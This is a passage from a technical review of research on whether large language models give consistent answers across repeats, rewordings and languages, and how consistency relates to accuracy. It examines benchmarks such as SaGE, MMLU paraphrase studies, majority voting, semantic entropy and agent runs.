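These equations cannot have produced the published scores. Each pᵢ log pᵢ is zero or negative, so SaGE could never be below 1, yet the published scores lie between 0.146 and 0.681. The usual definition of entropy has a minus sign in front of the sum, which was probably left out by mistake. But with the minus sign restored, the formula would reward disagreement. Five identical rules have an average similarity of 1 and equal weights of 1/5, which gives a SaGE of 0, while five almost unrelated rules have an average similarity near 0, which gives a SaGE near 1.

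The software probably calculated something more sensible. Across the 11 models, SaGE scores for answers to the moral questions have a correlation of about 0.9 with BERTScore, an established measure of similarity in meaning. The corrected formula would behave as described if it used distances instead of similarities. The software may have done this, but only the code could confirm it.

Human judgements also suggest that the scores are meaningful but imprecise. Annotators judged whether pairs of answers to 500 of the questions meant the same thing. SaGE's correlation with their judgements was 0.59, which accounts for about 35% of the variance, compared with 0.53 for BERTScore. The ranking of models depends on whether SaGE compares the answers or the rules. GPT-3.5 Turbo came first on answers, with 0.681, but third on rules, with 0.478, behind Llama 2-13B and Falcon-7B. GPT-4 scored below GPT-3.5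 Turbo on both.

The paper calls consistency "an intrinsic property" of a model, partly because of an experiment with temperature. As the temperature rose, a model's SaGE score hardly changed when it answered five rewordings of a question, but fell when it answered the identical question five times. The experiment therefore supports the claim only for consistency across rewordings. Even that consistency wasn't fixed, since telling GPT-3.5 which moral rule to follow raised its score from 0.438 to 0.548.

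### What nine models can show

Bonagiri and colleagues compared consistency with accuracy by applying SaGE to nine of the models on TruthfulQA and HellaSwag. HellaSwag is a test of common sense in which a model picks the most plausible of four continuations of a text.

| Model | SaGE, TruthfulQA | Accuracy, TruthfulQA | SaGE, HellaSwag | Accuracy, HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 0.258 | 0.357 | 0.164 | 0.313 |
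| OPT-1.3B | 0.258 | 0.260 | 0.162 | 0.537 |
| OPT-2.7B | 0.282 | 0.374 | 0.151 | 0.614 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.285 | 0.351 | 0.156 | 0.687 |
| OPT-13B | 0.315 | 0.341 | 0.146 | 0.712 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.421 | 0.567 | 0.529 | 0.756 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.577 | 0.343 | 0.289 | 0.781 |
| Llama 2-7B | 0.452 | 0.388 | 0.563 | 0.786 |
| Llama 2-13B | 0.559 | 0.374 | 0.520 | 0.819 |

The paper reports "no significant correlation" and concludes that accuracy and consistency are two different problems. Its table gives a Pearson correlation of 0.28 on TruthfulQA, with a 95% interval from −0.47 to 0.80, and 0.62 on HellaSwag, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.91. Both intervals include zero, so neither correlation is statistically significant, but both also include strong positive correlations, and 0.62 is itself fairly strong. With nine models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be significant. If the true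 correlation were 0.5, a study of this size would find no significant correlation about three times in four.

Finding "no significant correlation" among nine models is therefore weak evidence that accuracy and self-consistency are independent. Showing that a correlation is close to zero takes far more models, and researchers who returned to the question in 2025 tested 34.

Five of the nine models also come from a single family, OPT, which limits the variety of the sample. Almost all of the HellaSwag correlation comes from the gap between these five and the four newer models, which were both more accurate and more consistent. Within the OPT family, accuracy rose from 31% to 71% with size, while the SaGE score fell from 0.164 to 0.146. Among the four newer models, the correlation is about 0.1. These patterns within each group could be used to argue for independence, but groups of five and four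 are too small to settle the question. On TruthfulQA, eight of the nine models have accuracies between 26% and 39%, which is a narrow range in which to look for any relationship.

The two scores also measure different things, which testing more models would not fix. On HellaSwag, accuracy depends on picking one of four continuations, while SaGE compares texts that the model wrote itself. If a passage ends with a man pouring batter into a hot pan, a model could continue it with the man waiting for bubbles in one run and reaching for a spatula in another. Both continuations make sense, and the same model might pick the right option every time in the multiple-choice version, but its SaGE score would be low. A model that wrote the same dull sentence for every version of the passage would score high. Turning such continuations into moral rules of thumb makes the comparison even stranger.

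Differences in style between models may therefore account for part of the SaGE scores. A model trained to give chatbot-like replies may structure its answers the same way each time, which would make them look more alike whether or not they agreed. A test of whether accuracy and consistency go together should take both scores from the same answers. The paper does not state how its accuracy figures were obtained, so even on TruthfulQA it is unclear whether they come from the answers that SaGE compared.

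### Early results that pointed the other way

In the same period, other researchers found that better models were more consistent. *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems if They Can Solve Harder Ones?* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 models on 732 pairs of questions in mathematics, programming and following instructions. The harder question in each pair builds on the easier one. For example, the easier question asks how many bedrooms are in two houses with three bedrooms each, and the harder one asks how many windows are in those bedrooms if each has two. The "consistency score" is the probability that a model gets the easier question right, given that it got the harder one right.

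GPT-4 Turbo had the highest average score, 92.2%, and Baichuan2-7B the lowest, 51.0%. In programming, the Kendall rank correlation between accuracy on the harder questions and consistency was 0.80, so in about nine out of ten pairs of models, the more accurate model was also the more consistent. In mathematics, however, Claude 3 Opus was slightly more accurate than GPT-4 Turbo on the harder questions but slightly less consistent.

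This consistency score, like others that require correct answers, will rise almost automatically with accuracy. GPT-4 Turbo answered 96.2% of the easier mathematics questions correctly, and its consistency score in mathematics was 96.8%, hardly more than its accuracy alone would give.

Yang and colleagues also calculated a relative score, which adjusts for accuracy. It is 0% if success on the harder question makes success on the easier one no more likely, and 100% if consistency reaches the estimated maximum for a model of that ability. On this measure, the stronger models lose their advantage. In programming, GPT-4 Turbo scored 34.8% and Llama 2-70B 81.5%, although GPT-4 Turbo solved about four times as many of the harder problems. Across the 19 models, the correlation between the relative score and accuracy on the harder questions is −0.89 in programming, −0.46 in mathematics and 0.03 in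 following instructions.

The relative score is less reliable at the top of the scale, where the lower and upper estimates are close together. For Claude 3 Opus in mathematics they were only 1.6 percentage points apart, so a tiny change in its results could have raised its relative score well above 0.6%. This may partly explain the negative correlations, which don't prove that stronger models are less consistent. But the 0.80 is not strong evidence against independence either, because accuracy is built into the score.

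Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023) came closer to separating accuracy from self-consistency in *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity* by using questions with more than one right answer. They gave models the start of a number sequence and a list of the rules that could have produced it. For example, after 7, 11, 15, the next number is 19 under one rule on the list and 15 under another. The model gave the next number in response to one prompt and the rule in response to a separate one. The pair counted as consistent if the rule produced both the original sequence and the model's next number. A model can fail this test of logical consistency even when both of its answers are correct.

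| Model | Accuracy, next number | Accuracy, rule | Consistency | Consistency expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 66.0% | 31.2% | 66.9% | 8.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77.6% | 50.3% | 74.7% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4 | 78.6% | 59.1% | 82.2% | 15.2% |

The accuracy columns come from sequences with only one valid continuation. Accuracy still affects the consistency score, because a rule that does not fit the original sequence counts as inconsistent. Bartsch and colleagues allowed for this by estimating how often each model's answers would match if it chose at random among the valid ones, given its accuracy. That estimate rose by 6.7 percentage points from text-davinci-003 to GPT-4, while actual consistency rose by 15.4 points, so higher accuracy does not seem to explain the whole increase.

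The pattern held when the researchers changed the prompts. Even telling the models to choose randomly among the possible answers made little difference to how often their answers matched. When the researchers wrote the sequences in binary, which they expected to be harder, giving correct rules and being consistent were still closely correlated. But all three models came from OpenAI, and each was more capable than the one before. With only three models, anything that improved with each release would appear to rise with accuracy.

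The models' assessments of their own consistency were also inaccurate. Text-davinci-003 and GPT-3.5 Turbo tended to label their two answers consistent when they weren't, while GPT-4 underestimated how often its answers matched. All the consistency figures come from runs at temperature zero, which the researchers chose as a best case. When choosing the next number, text-davinci-003 usually also gave substantial probability to other valid continuations. At a higher temperature it would have picked those more often, and its consistency would probably have been below 67%.

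## Reworded multiple-choice questions

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, tested 34 models, compared with nine in the SaGE experiment, and measured accuracy and rewording consistency on the same questions. Among larger models, the more accurate ones were also more consistent. Among smaller models, the correlation was negative, but a few models that gave the same answer to every question probably account for most of this.

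### Six versions of each question

The questions came from six tests with four options per question: ARC-C, OpenBookQA and SciQ (science), RACE (reading comprehension), MMLU (57 academic subjects) and HellaSwag. GPT-4o mini paraphrased each of the roughly 53,000 questions five times, and the options stayed in the same order. Each model had to answer with a number from 1 to 4. The researchers used greedy decoding and counted a model as consistent on a question if it gave the same answer to all six versions.

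On average, models gave more than one answer to 15–30% of the questions, depending on the test. They gave three or four different answers to a question in at most 5.5% of cases on any test.

Lunardi and colleagues then plotted accuracy against consistency, with one point for each model on each test. They split the models by number of parameters, the values a model learns in training. The correlation was −0.51 for models with up to 15 billion parameters and +0.79 for larger models. Together the points form a U, with consistency high at both ends of the accuracy scale and lower in the middle.

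The +0.79 correlation is limited evidence that more accurate models are more consistent. Only eight of the models are known to have more than 15 billion parameters, and each appears six times. The tests also differ in difficulty. These eight models scored 63–74% on RACE and 88–95% on SciQ, and models in general were least consistent on RACE. A harder test lowers both accuracy and consistency for every model, so the correlation would be positive even if more accurate models were no more consistent on any one test. Separate correlations for each test would show how much of the 0.79 comes from differences between models.

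### Models that always pick the same option

Lunardi and colleagues suggest that weak models repeat their answers because they understand too little of a question for its wording to matter. They acknowledge that this does not explain why the models that change their answers least are also wrong most often. The accuracy figures for the six weakest models, all in the smaller group, suggest a simpler explanation.

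| Model | ARC-C | HellaSwag | MMLU | OpenBookQA | RACE | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 22% | 25% | 23% | 27% | 22% | 25% |
| BLOOM-7B1 | 22% | 25% | 23% | 27% | 22% | 25% |
| BLOOM-560M | 22% | 25% | 23% | 27% | 22% | 25% |
| EuroLLM-1.7B | 22% | 25% | 23% | 27% | 22% | 25% |
| Gemma-7B | 22% | 25% | 23% | 27% | 23% | 25% |
| Mistral Nemo (base) | 22% | 25% | 23% | 27% | 22% | 26% |

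Four of these models have identical scores on all six tests, and the other two differ from them by one point on one test. Random guessing would not produce these scores. On a test as long as MMLU, with about 19,000 questions, a guesser would score very close to 25%, not 23%.

A model that always answered "1" would get about these scores. According to *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023), the first option is correct in 22.9% of MMLU questions and 22.6% of ARC questions, while every other position is correct at least 24% of the time. The small mismatch on ARC may arise because Lunardi and colleagues added some training questions to the test set. Their prompt also ended with an example in which the answer was "1", which weak models may have copied.

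This is an inference from the scores, and Lunardi and colleagues do not report it. It fits two of their other results. A few models gave a single answer to nearly 100% of the questions. On MMLU, five models scored about the same on the paraphrases as on the originals, as a model with a fixed answer must. They have released all the models' predictions, so the inference can be checked directly.

Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported similar habits in *Unveiling Selection Biases*. Llama 2-7B chose option A on 57% of ARC questions and never chose D. When they swapped the two options in each Winogrande question, Llama 2-7B and the much larger Llama 2-70B both changed their answer every time. Both apparently stuck to a position whatever option it held. Such a model can give the same answer however a question is reworded, yet change its answer whenever the two options are swapped.

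A few models that always give the same answer can reverse the correlation between accuracy and consistency. Suppose six models have accuracies of 30%, 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%, and their consistency rises in equal steps from 50% to 80%. Adding two models that always answer "1", with 24% accuracy and 100% consistency, lowers the correlation from 1 to −0.2. These two make up a quarter of the hypothetical group, about the same share as the six weakest models among Lunardi and colleagues' 25 small ones.

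The correlation of −0.51 is therefore poor evidence that better models are less consistent. The six models may not account for all of the negative correlation, since five other small models scored only 25–27% on HellaSwag and may have favoured one option there too. Recalculating the correlation without the constant-answer models would show whether it remains negative among models whose answers depend on the question.

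### Whether a paraphrase asks the same question

A model that answers a paraphrase differently is inconsistent only if the paraphrase kept the question's meaning. Lunardi and colleagues told GPT-4o mini to avoid negations and to complete sentence fragments "in a natural way", which could have changed some questions. Many HellaSwag items, for example, are unfinished passages, so completing one could alter what the model being tested has to choose.

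Lunardi and colleagues checked their paraphrases indirectly. As they added paraphrases one at a time, the share of questions that always got the same answer fell steadily, and adding them in reverse order gave nearly the same curve. Average accuracy was 54% on both the first and the last paraphrase. These checks show that the later paraphrases were about as good as the earlier ones, but can't rule out that some of both changed the question's meaning, since a steady rate of faulty paraphrases would give the same results. Some of the 15–30% may therefore come from the paraphrases instead of the models, and how much will be unknown until the researchers do the manual checks they plan.

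*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used stricter checks on paraphrases. It discarded those that shared too many words with the original question. GPT-4.1 mini then judged whether each remaining paraphrase asked for exactly the same information, and a second model tested whether each version implied the other. Human annotators examined about 1,250 of the surviving pairs and judged that 92–98% asked the same thing. Models' answers were still unstable. In the worst case, a model's answers to different versions of a question received conflicting labels, such as "correct" and "incorrect", on 47% of the questions.

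### Lower scores, similar rankings

Lunardi and colleagues also tested whether rewording changes how models rank. For each test, they made 1,000 mixed sets by choosing one of the six wordings of each question at random. They then compared each model's median accuracy on these sets with its accuracy on the original questions. Most models did worse on the mixed sets. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models lost accuracy and one gained. But the rankings barely changed. The Kendall rank correlation (τ) between the original and mixed-set rankings was above 0.9 on every test, so at least 95% of model pairs kept the same order.

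The high τ weakens the practical case for testing with several wordings, at least for a buyer who only wants to know which model is more accurate. It does not show which model will change its answers less, because two models can keep their ranks while one changes far more answers than the other. The τ is also high partly because the models' average accuracies ranged widely, from 24% to 87%, and rewording is very unlikely to reverse the order of two models 40 points apart.

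In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and found that a single type of alteration changed the ranking in 63% of cases. Their alterations included typos and stray characters as well as paraphrases. Despite the apparent conflict, this result and the previous one could both hold even for the same alterations, because swapping one pair of neighbours among eight models changes the ranking but leaves τ at 0.93. Among 34 models, a τ of 0.9 allows about 28 reversed pairs. A buyer choosing between two models with similar scores could easily be comparing one of those pairs.

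In the same experiments, newer commercial models differed in how well they handled paraphrases. Across six multiple-choice tests, the most damaging of three kinds of paraphrase lowered accuracy by an average of 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.7 points for GPT-5. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its accuracy may drop less with its normal settings. A language model classified 99.8% of a sample of the paraphrased questions as keeping all the information needed to answer.

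Romanou and colleagues also estimate how much of the variation in a model's right and wrong answers comes from the prompt and how much from question difficulty. The prompt's share equals 1 − ρ, where ρ is the clustering index calculated over altered prompts instead of identical repeats. This share was as high as one half for some models. They ran each version of the prompt only once, so the share also includes any variation between identical runs.

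### Similar accuracy, different consistency

*SCORE*, a set of tests from the chip company NVIDIA, changes one thing at a time. Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025) used it to test nine open models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. In separate experiments, they asked each question with ten different prompts, moved the correct answer to each position in turn, and repeated the identical prompt five times at a temperature of 0.7, with a different random seed (the starting value for the random sampling) each time. For each experiment, they report a range of accuracies and a consistency rate, the share of pairs of answers that match.

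| Model (MMLU-Pro) | Five seeds: accuracy / consistency | Option orders: accuracy / consistency | Ten prompts: accuracy / consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 44.6% / 92.5% | 44.4% / 65.9% | 41.3% / 49.1% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 45.1% / 54.4% | 46.2% / 59.6% | 44.4% / 47.9% |
| Llama 3-70B | 57.4% / 79.8% | 57.5% / 76.1% | 59.1% / 70.8% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 66.5% / 74.8% | 67.0% / 76.6% | 65.7% / 72.0% |
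| Llama 3.1-405B | 72.7% / 83.3% | 73.1% / 83.1% | 72.8% / 79.8% |

Qwen2-7B and Llama 3.1-8B were almost equally accurate when the prompt stayed the same, but Qwen2-7B's run-to-run consistency was 38 points higher. It had the highest run-to-run consistency of all nine models and nearly the lowest accuracy. When the prompts changed, its consistency advantage over Llama 3.1-8B shrank to about one point. Qwen2-7B likely gives nearly all the probability to one answer, so sampling seldom picks another, but changing the prompt can still change which answer that is.

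In the full results for the nine models, the correlation between accuracy and consistency was 0.98 across prompts, 0.93 across option orders and 0.56 across seeds. Without Qwen2-7B, the correlation across seeds would be 0.91. Correlations this high are not mathematically inevitable. At Llama 3.1-405B's accuracy, two runs must agree on at least 54% of ten-option questions, but they agreed on 83%. Nalbandyan and colleagues conclude that accuracy and consistency are correlated but that higher accuracy does not guarantee higher consistency. For example, Llama 3.1-70B was 9 points more accurate than Llama 3-70B over the five seeds but 5 points less consistent.

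A model's accuracy can stay stable while its answers change. Over the five seeds, Llama 3.1-405B's accuracy stayed between 72.6% and 72.9%, but it gave the same answer all five times on only 73.4% of questions. Models with similar best scores can also differ in their lowest scores and in consistency. On AGIEval, a collection of questions from standardised exams, Yi-1.5 34B's accuracy ranged from 60.6% to 71.1% across set-ups and Llama 3-70B's from 68.8% to 72.4%, excluding one prompt that sharply lowered every model's accuracy. Llama 3-70B's consistency was 13 points higher than Yi's.

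Some of the ten prompts ask the model to think step by step, while the one that lowered every model's accuracy tells it to reply with a single letter. Part of the inconsistency across prompts therefore comes from asking the model to work in a different way, rather than from differences in phrasing.

### When models write their own answers

Choosing from a list limits how much a model's answers can vary. Faghih and colleagues had 13 models, from Qwen3 0.6B to GPT-4.1, write free-form answers to factual and mathematical questions, always with deterministic decoding. For each model, they report how often its answers to the different wordings of a question received more than one label. Treating the remaining questions as consistent gives these correlations across the 13 models:

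| Test | Correlation between accuracy and rewording consistency |
|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.98 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 0.85 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.83 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | −0.11 |

Every model was at least 62% accurate on GSM8K, and in that range the limit that accuracy sets on consistency tends to make the two rise together. But the relationship also appears on TruthfulQA, where accuracy ranged from 17% to 76%.

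The results on SimpleQA probably differ for much the same reason as those for Lunardi and colleagues' small models. The two most consistent models on SimpleQA, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, declined to answer more than 95% of the questions on a subset of the test. A model that nearly always declines will look consistent even if it can't answer any of the questions correctly.

Models with nearly the same accuracy differed in consistency. On MATH-500, Qwen3 1.7B and Qwen3 8B solved 80.7% and 81.1% of the original problems, but received conflicting labels on 21.5% and 9.1% of them. Accuracy can also stay the same while many individual results change. On TruthfulQA, Qwen3 1.7B was 16.9% accurate both on the original wording and when Faghih and colleagues took the most common label across wordings. The two labels differed on 23% of questions, but the gains and losses in accuracy cancelled out.

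The same thing happens with models that read medical images. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) reports that paraphrasing the questions changed four pathology models' answers on 8–23% of items but had no detectable effect on their accuracy.

The effect of step-by-step reasoning on accuracy and consistency varies. When Lunardi and colleagues had models write out five chains of reasoning and took a majority vote, accuracy usually rose by less than 3% and consistency fell by about 7%. Many of those models could not follow the reasoning prompt reliably. Faghih and colleagues found that the Qwen3 models, which have a built-in reasoning mode, became both more accurate and more consistent when they used it.

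### The same question in other languages

Translation is a more drastic kind of rewording. Qi, Fernández and Bisazza studied consistency across languages in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (2023). *MuBench* (2025) extended such comparisons to 61 languages and found that more accurate models tended to be more consistent. GPT-4o was an exception on MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. It was less accurate than several open models but about as consistent or more consistent.

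Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, tested whether consistency can rise by more than accuracy explains. They compared ways of prompting models to answer factual questions in 13 languages. In the baseline, the model answered directly in the language of the question. In the alternative, it worked through the question in all 13 languages, and the most common answer was used. Accuracy rose from 54.6% to 72.3%, and the share of matching answers between pairs of languages rose from 49.8% to 74.1%.

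To find out how much of that rise came from accuracy, they sorted pairs of answers by whether both, one or neither was right. They took the consistency rate in each group under the baseline method and applied it to the mix of groups under the new method, which predicted 68.1% consistency. Higher accuracy therefore accounts for about 18 of the 24 points gained. The other 6 may come from the voting, since every version of a question now draws on the same 13 languages and is more likely to end with the same answer, right or wrong. With reasoning only in the language of the question, the gain beyond what accuracy explains was just 1.7 points.

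Training can also improve one property more than the other. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) compared training methods on 60,000 facts in 12 languages. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, gave the highest accuracy on questions like those in training but not the highest consistency. Another method, DCO, improved consistency the most, but the improvement did not carry over to answers the model wrote freely.

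## Whether a repeated answer is more likely to be right

Someone who doubts a model's answer can ask the same question again, and will probably trust the answer more if it doesn't change. That trust is justified if, across questions, the model repeats its right answers more consistently than its wrong ones. Comparing models can't establish this, because a model may be more accurate and more consistent than others and still repeat its wrong answers as consistently as its right ones.

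### When majority voting helps

Majority voting over samples relies on more frequent answers being more likely to be right. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced the method for multi-step reasoning problems in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They had models write out their reasoning, sampled 40 solutions to each problem and chose the most common final answer. On the school mathematics test GSM8K, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% with a single greedy answer to 74.4%.

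The method assumes that different lines of correct reasoning lead to the same answer, while mistakes lead to many different ones. When this assumption fails, voting lowers accuracy. The table compares three hypothetical questions.

| How often the model gives each answer | Right on a single run | Right after a vote of 40 | Right when two runs match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer 40%, six wrong answers 10% each | 40% | about 99% | 73% |
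| Right answer 40%, one wrong answer 60% | 40% | about 10% | 31% |
| The same wrong answer every time | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The success rate is the same on the first two questions. Voting helps on the first because the right answer is the most common one, and it hurts on the second because a wrong answer is more common. With more samples, the accuracy of the vote approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right.

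In Wang and colleagues' experiments, UL2-20B, the smallest model tested, scored 0.0% at joining the last letters of four words, with or without voting. Weighting each of PaLM-540B's solutions by the probability the model gave it worked no better than counting how often each answer appeared, because right and wrong solutions had similar probabilities.

### Disagreement as a warning

Voting always produces an answer, even when the samples barely agree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used the disagreement itself to flag answers that a model may have made up. Their method samples ten answers to a question and has a language model group those that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other. If P(c) is the probability of group c, the semantic entropy is

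SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

In the simplest version, P(c) is the share of answers that fall in group c. Ten answers that all have the same meaning give an entropy of 0, an even split between two meanings gives 0.69, and ten different meanings give 2.30. High entropy suggests that the answer is arbitrary. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes named the right mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a different one, G12D.

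Farquhar and colleagues measured how well this works with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of models and tests, compared with 0.69 for entropy based on exact wording. Grouping by meaning can still raise false alarms. One model dated the launch of a television service to "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others, and the method counted these as different answers.

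Even two runs can show that a model's repeated answers are more likely to be right than its changed ones. *Performance of the Large Language Models* (2025) reports the results of giving four systems the same 237 questions from China's nurse licensing exam twice. GPT-4o repeated its answer on 166 questions and was right on 142 of them, or 86%. On the other 71 it gave two different answers, at most one of which could be right, so its accuracy there was at most 50%. DeepSeek V3 repeated its answer on 206 questions and was right on 192 of them, or 93%.

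If fewer than half of a model's repeated answers are right, the same arithmetic allows changed answers to be right more often than repeated ones.

### Agents that take the same steps

An agent can reach the same answer by different steps, so comparing its actions is another way to check consistency. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, tested agents built on four models with 200 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several passages. The agents could search for titles, retrieve a text or submit an answer. Each agent attempted each question ten times at a temperature of 0.7, and Mehta counted the distinct sequences of actions.

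On questions where an agent used at most two sequences, its accuracy was 82–87%, depending on the model. On questions where it used four or more, accuracy was 41–65%. The difference was largest for Gemini 3 Pro (45 points) and smallest for Llama 3.1 70B (18 points).

Mehta then tested two ways of using repeated runs. Taking a majority vote of three raised accuracy by 2 points at most. Answering only when all three runs gave the same answer worked better for three models:

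| Model | Accuracy, single run | Accuracy when three runs agree | Share of questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Mehta attributes the small gain from voting to the way agents fail. A wrong search early on can commit an agent to a wrong path, and if the agent repeats that search in most runs, voting can't correct the answer. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison with Wang and colleagues' larger gains is uneven because they took 40 samples and Mehta took three. With ten runs, the gain was 4.4 points for Llama, but still less than 1 point for GPT-5 and zero for Gemini.

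Gemini's result in the table probably reflects how the study counted agreement. Its overall accuracy implies that it was right about 70% of the time on questions where its three runs did not all agree. If only one answer to each question could count as right, at most two of the three runs could be right, which limits accuracy on those questions to 67%. Some of the disagreements must have been between differently worded answers that the scorer accepted as right. Grouping answers by meaning, as semantic entropy does, might have made agreement a better sign that Gemini was right.

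Consistency between runs was still a better guide to whether an answer was right than the agents' own confidence ratings. Mehta asked three of the models to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The ratings had an AUROC of 0.48–0.55 for detecting wrong answers, close to guessing, compared with 0.65–0.74 for consistency between runs.

### How difficulty confounds the relation

Models tend to be both more accurate and more consistent on easy questions than on hard ones. Consistency and accuracy can therefore be correlated even if, among equally hard questions, a consistent answer is no more likely to be right than an inconsistent one.

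Suppose a test has 100 easy questions, on which a model is right 90% of the time, and 100 hard ones, on which it is right 30% of the time. These rates are the same for stable and unstable answers. The model gives stable answers to 80 of the easy questions and 20 of the hard ones. Over the whole test, 78% of its stable answers are right, compared with 42% of its unstable ones. The 36-point difference arises entirely because most of the stable answers are to easy questions and most of the unstable ones are to hard questions.

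Such a difference would still help a user who faces the same mix of questions and can't tell which are hard, because a stable answer suggests that the question was easy. It wouldn't help someone who asks only hard questions.

To check for this, Mehta sorted the questions into easy (at least 80%), medium (40–79%) and hard (below 40%) by the average accuracy of all four models. The table gives the accuracy on questions with at most two action sequences minus accuracy on those with four or more, in percentage points.

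| Model | All 200 questions | Easy (132) | Medium (32) | Hard (36) | Hard, with looser scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | +45.3 | +16.5 | +34.3 | −4.2 | +11.5 |
| GPT-5 | +32.8 | +6.8 | +15.0 | +8.9 | +16.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +26.1 | −0.5 | +6.4 | −5.8 | +9.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +17.6 | +11.2 | +6.7 | −5.6 | +8.9 |

The differences are mostly much smaller within each level of difficulty than over the whole test. When Mehta controlled for difficulty as a continuous variable, the correlation between the number of sequences and accuracy remained strong for Gemini (−0.49), was weak for GPT-5 and Llama (both −0.16), and disappeared for Claude (0.01). Claude got more than 90% of the easy questions right whether or not its actions varied, so consistency could predict little about its accuracy on them.

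On the hard questions, consistency went with lower accuracy for three of the four models, but this is weak evidence that consistency is a bad sign on such questions. The study counts each model's attempts at a question as one case. Of the 61 consistent hard cases, meaning those with at most two action sequences, 52 had a wrong majority answer. Each model had only 9 to 20 of these cases, so differences of 4 to 6 points amount to about one case or less. Mehta also found that roughly 30% of the 52 "wrong" cases were scoring mistakes. For example, the scorer rejected "Pasek and Paul" because the answer key had "Pasek & Paul". With a looser rule for matching answers, the reversal disappeared for all three models.

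Mehta defined difficulty by the four models' average accuracy, which makes such scoring mistakes more likely to land in the hard group. If all four models consistently give a right answer that the scorer rejects, their average accuracy is 0%, and an easy question is classed as hard. The definition also makes a high rate of wrong answers in the hard group almost inevitable. A better measure of difficulty would come from other models or from people.

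If 30% of the 52 cases were right, about 36 of the 61, or roughly 60%, were still wrong. So when the agent took almost the same steps every time on these questions, it was wrong more often than right, even though consistent cases did slightly better than inconsistent ones under the looser scoring.

How well consistency predicts correctness may also depend on what an agent repeats. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times each on 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact's address and sending an email. Yagubyan measured separately whether an agent called the same tools in the same order and whether it gave them the same arguments, such as names, dates and search terms. Stable tool sequences predicted correct results, with a correlation of 0.32. Where the sequences were most alike, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% where they varied more.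 The correlation for stable arguments was only 0.12, which could be due to chance.

The difference makes sense because looking up "alice" instead of "Alice" changes an argument but finds the same person, while skipping the lookup can make the task fail. But the scoring created part of the correlation with tool sequences, since a run counted as correct only if it called every necessary tool. An agent that left one out in some runs therefore lost both consistency and accuracy. The correlation also pools easy and hard tasks, and with only 19 tasks the gap between 0.32 and 0.12 may be due to chance. About one run in ten was wrong even where tool sequences were most stable, although Yagubyan takes the result to rule out agents that are consistently wrong.

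### Errors that repeat

Consistent errors limit all of these methods. In *Comparative evaluation and performance of large language models* (*Critical Care*, 2025), Workum, Volkers and colleagues asked five models each of 100 intensive-care exam questions ten times. They counted a model as consistent on a question if it gave the same answer at least eight times.

| Model | Questions answered consistently | Share of those answers that were wrong |
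|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 100% | 19.0% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 93% | 23.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92% | 18.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 74% | 32.4% |

GPT-4o's repeated answers were only slightly more likely to be right than its answers overall. Of 100 questions, it answered 85 consistently right, 11 consistently wrong and four inconsistently, so its most common answer was right on between 85 and 89. Excluding the four inconsistent questions left 88.5% right, an improvement of at most 3.5 points. Mistral Large had no inconsistent answers to exclude, so repetition could not help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Workum and colleagues set the temperature to zero to get the most consistent results, but this also removes most of the variation that could show when a model is uncertain.

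Repetition is better evidence that an answer is right when a higher temperature makes the sampling more random, though fewer answers are then repeated consistently. In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) asked open models the same multiple-choice questions ten times at each of three temperatures. They called an answer "sure" if it appeared at least nine times. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, Llama 3 8B gave sure answers to 53% of questions at a temperature of 0.3, and 81% of those answers were right. At a temperature of 1.0, it gave sure answers to only 11% of questions, but 94% of those answers were right.

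Larger models gave much more stable answers, which made repetition less useful for finding their errors. These are results on MMLU-Redux at a temperature of 0.3, with the last two columns calculated from the published shares:

| Model | Stable and right | Stable and wrong | Unstable and wrong | Stable answers that were right | Errors that were unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.1 8B Instruct | 56% | 21% | 14% | 73% | 40% |
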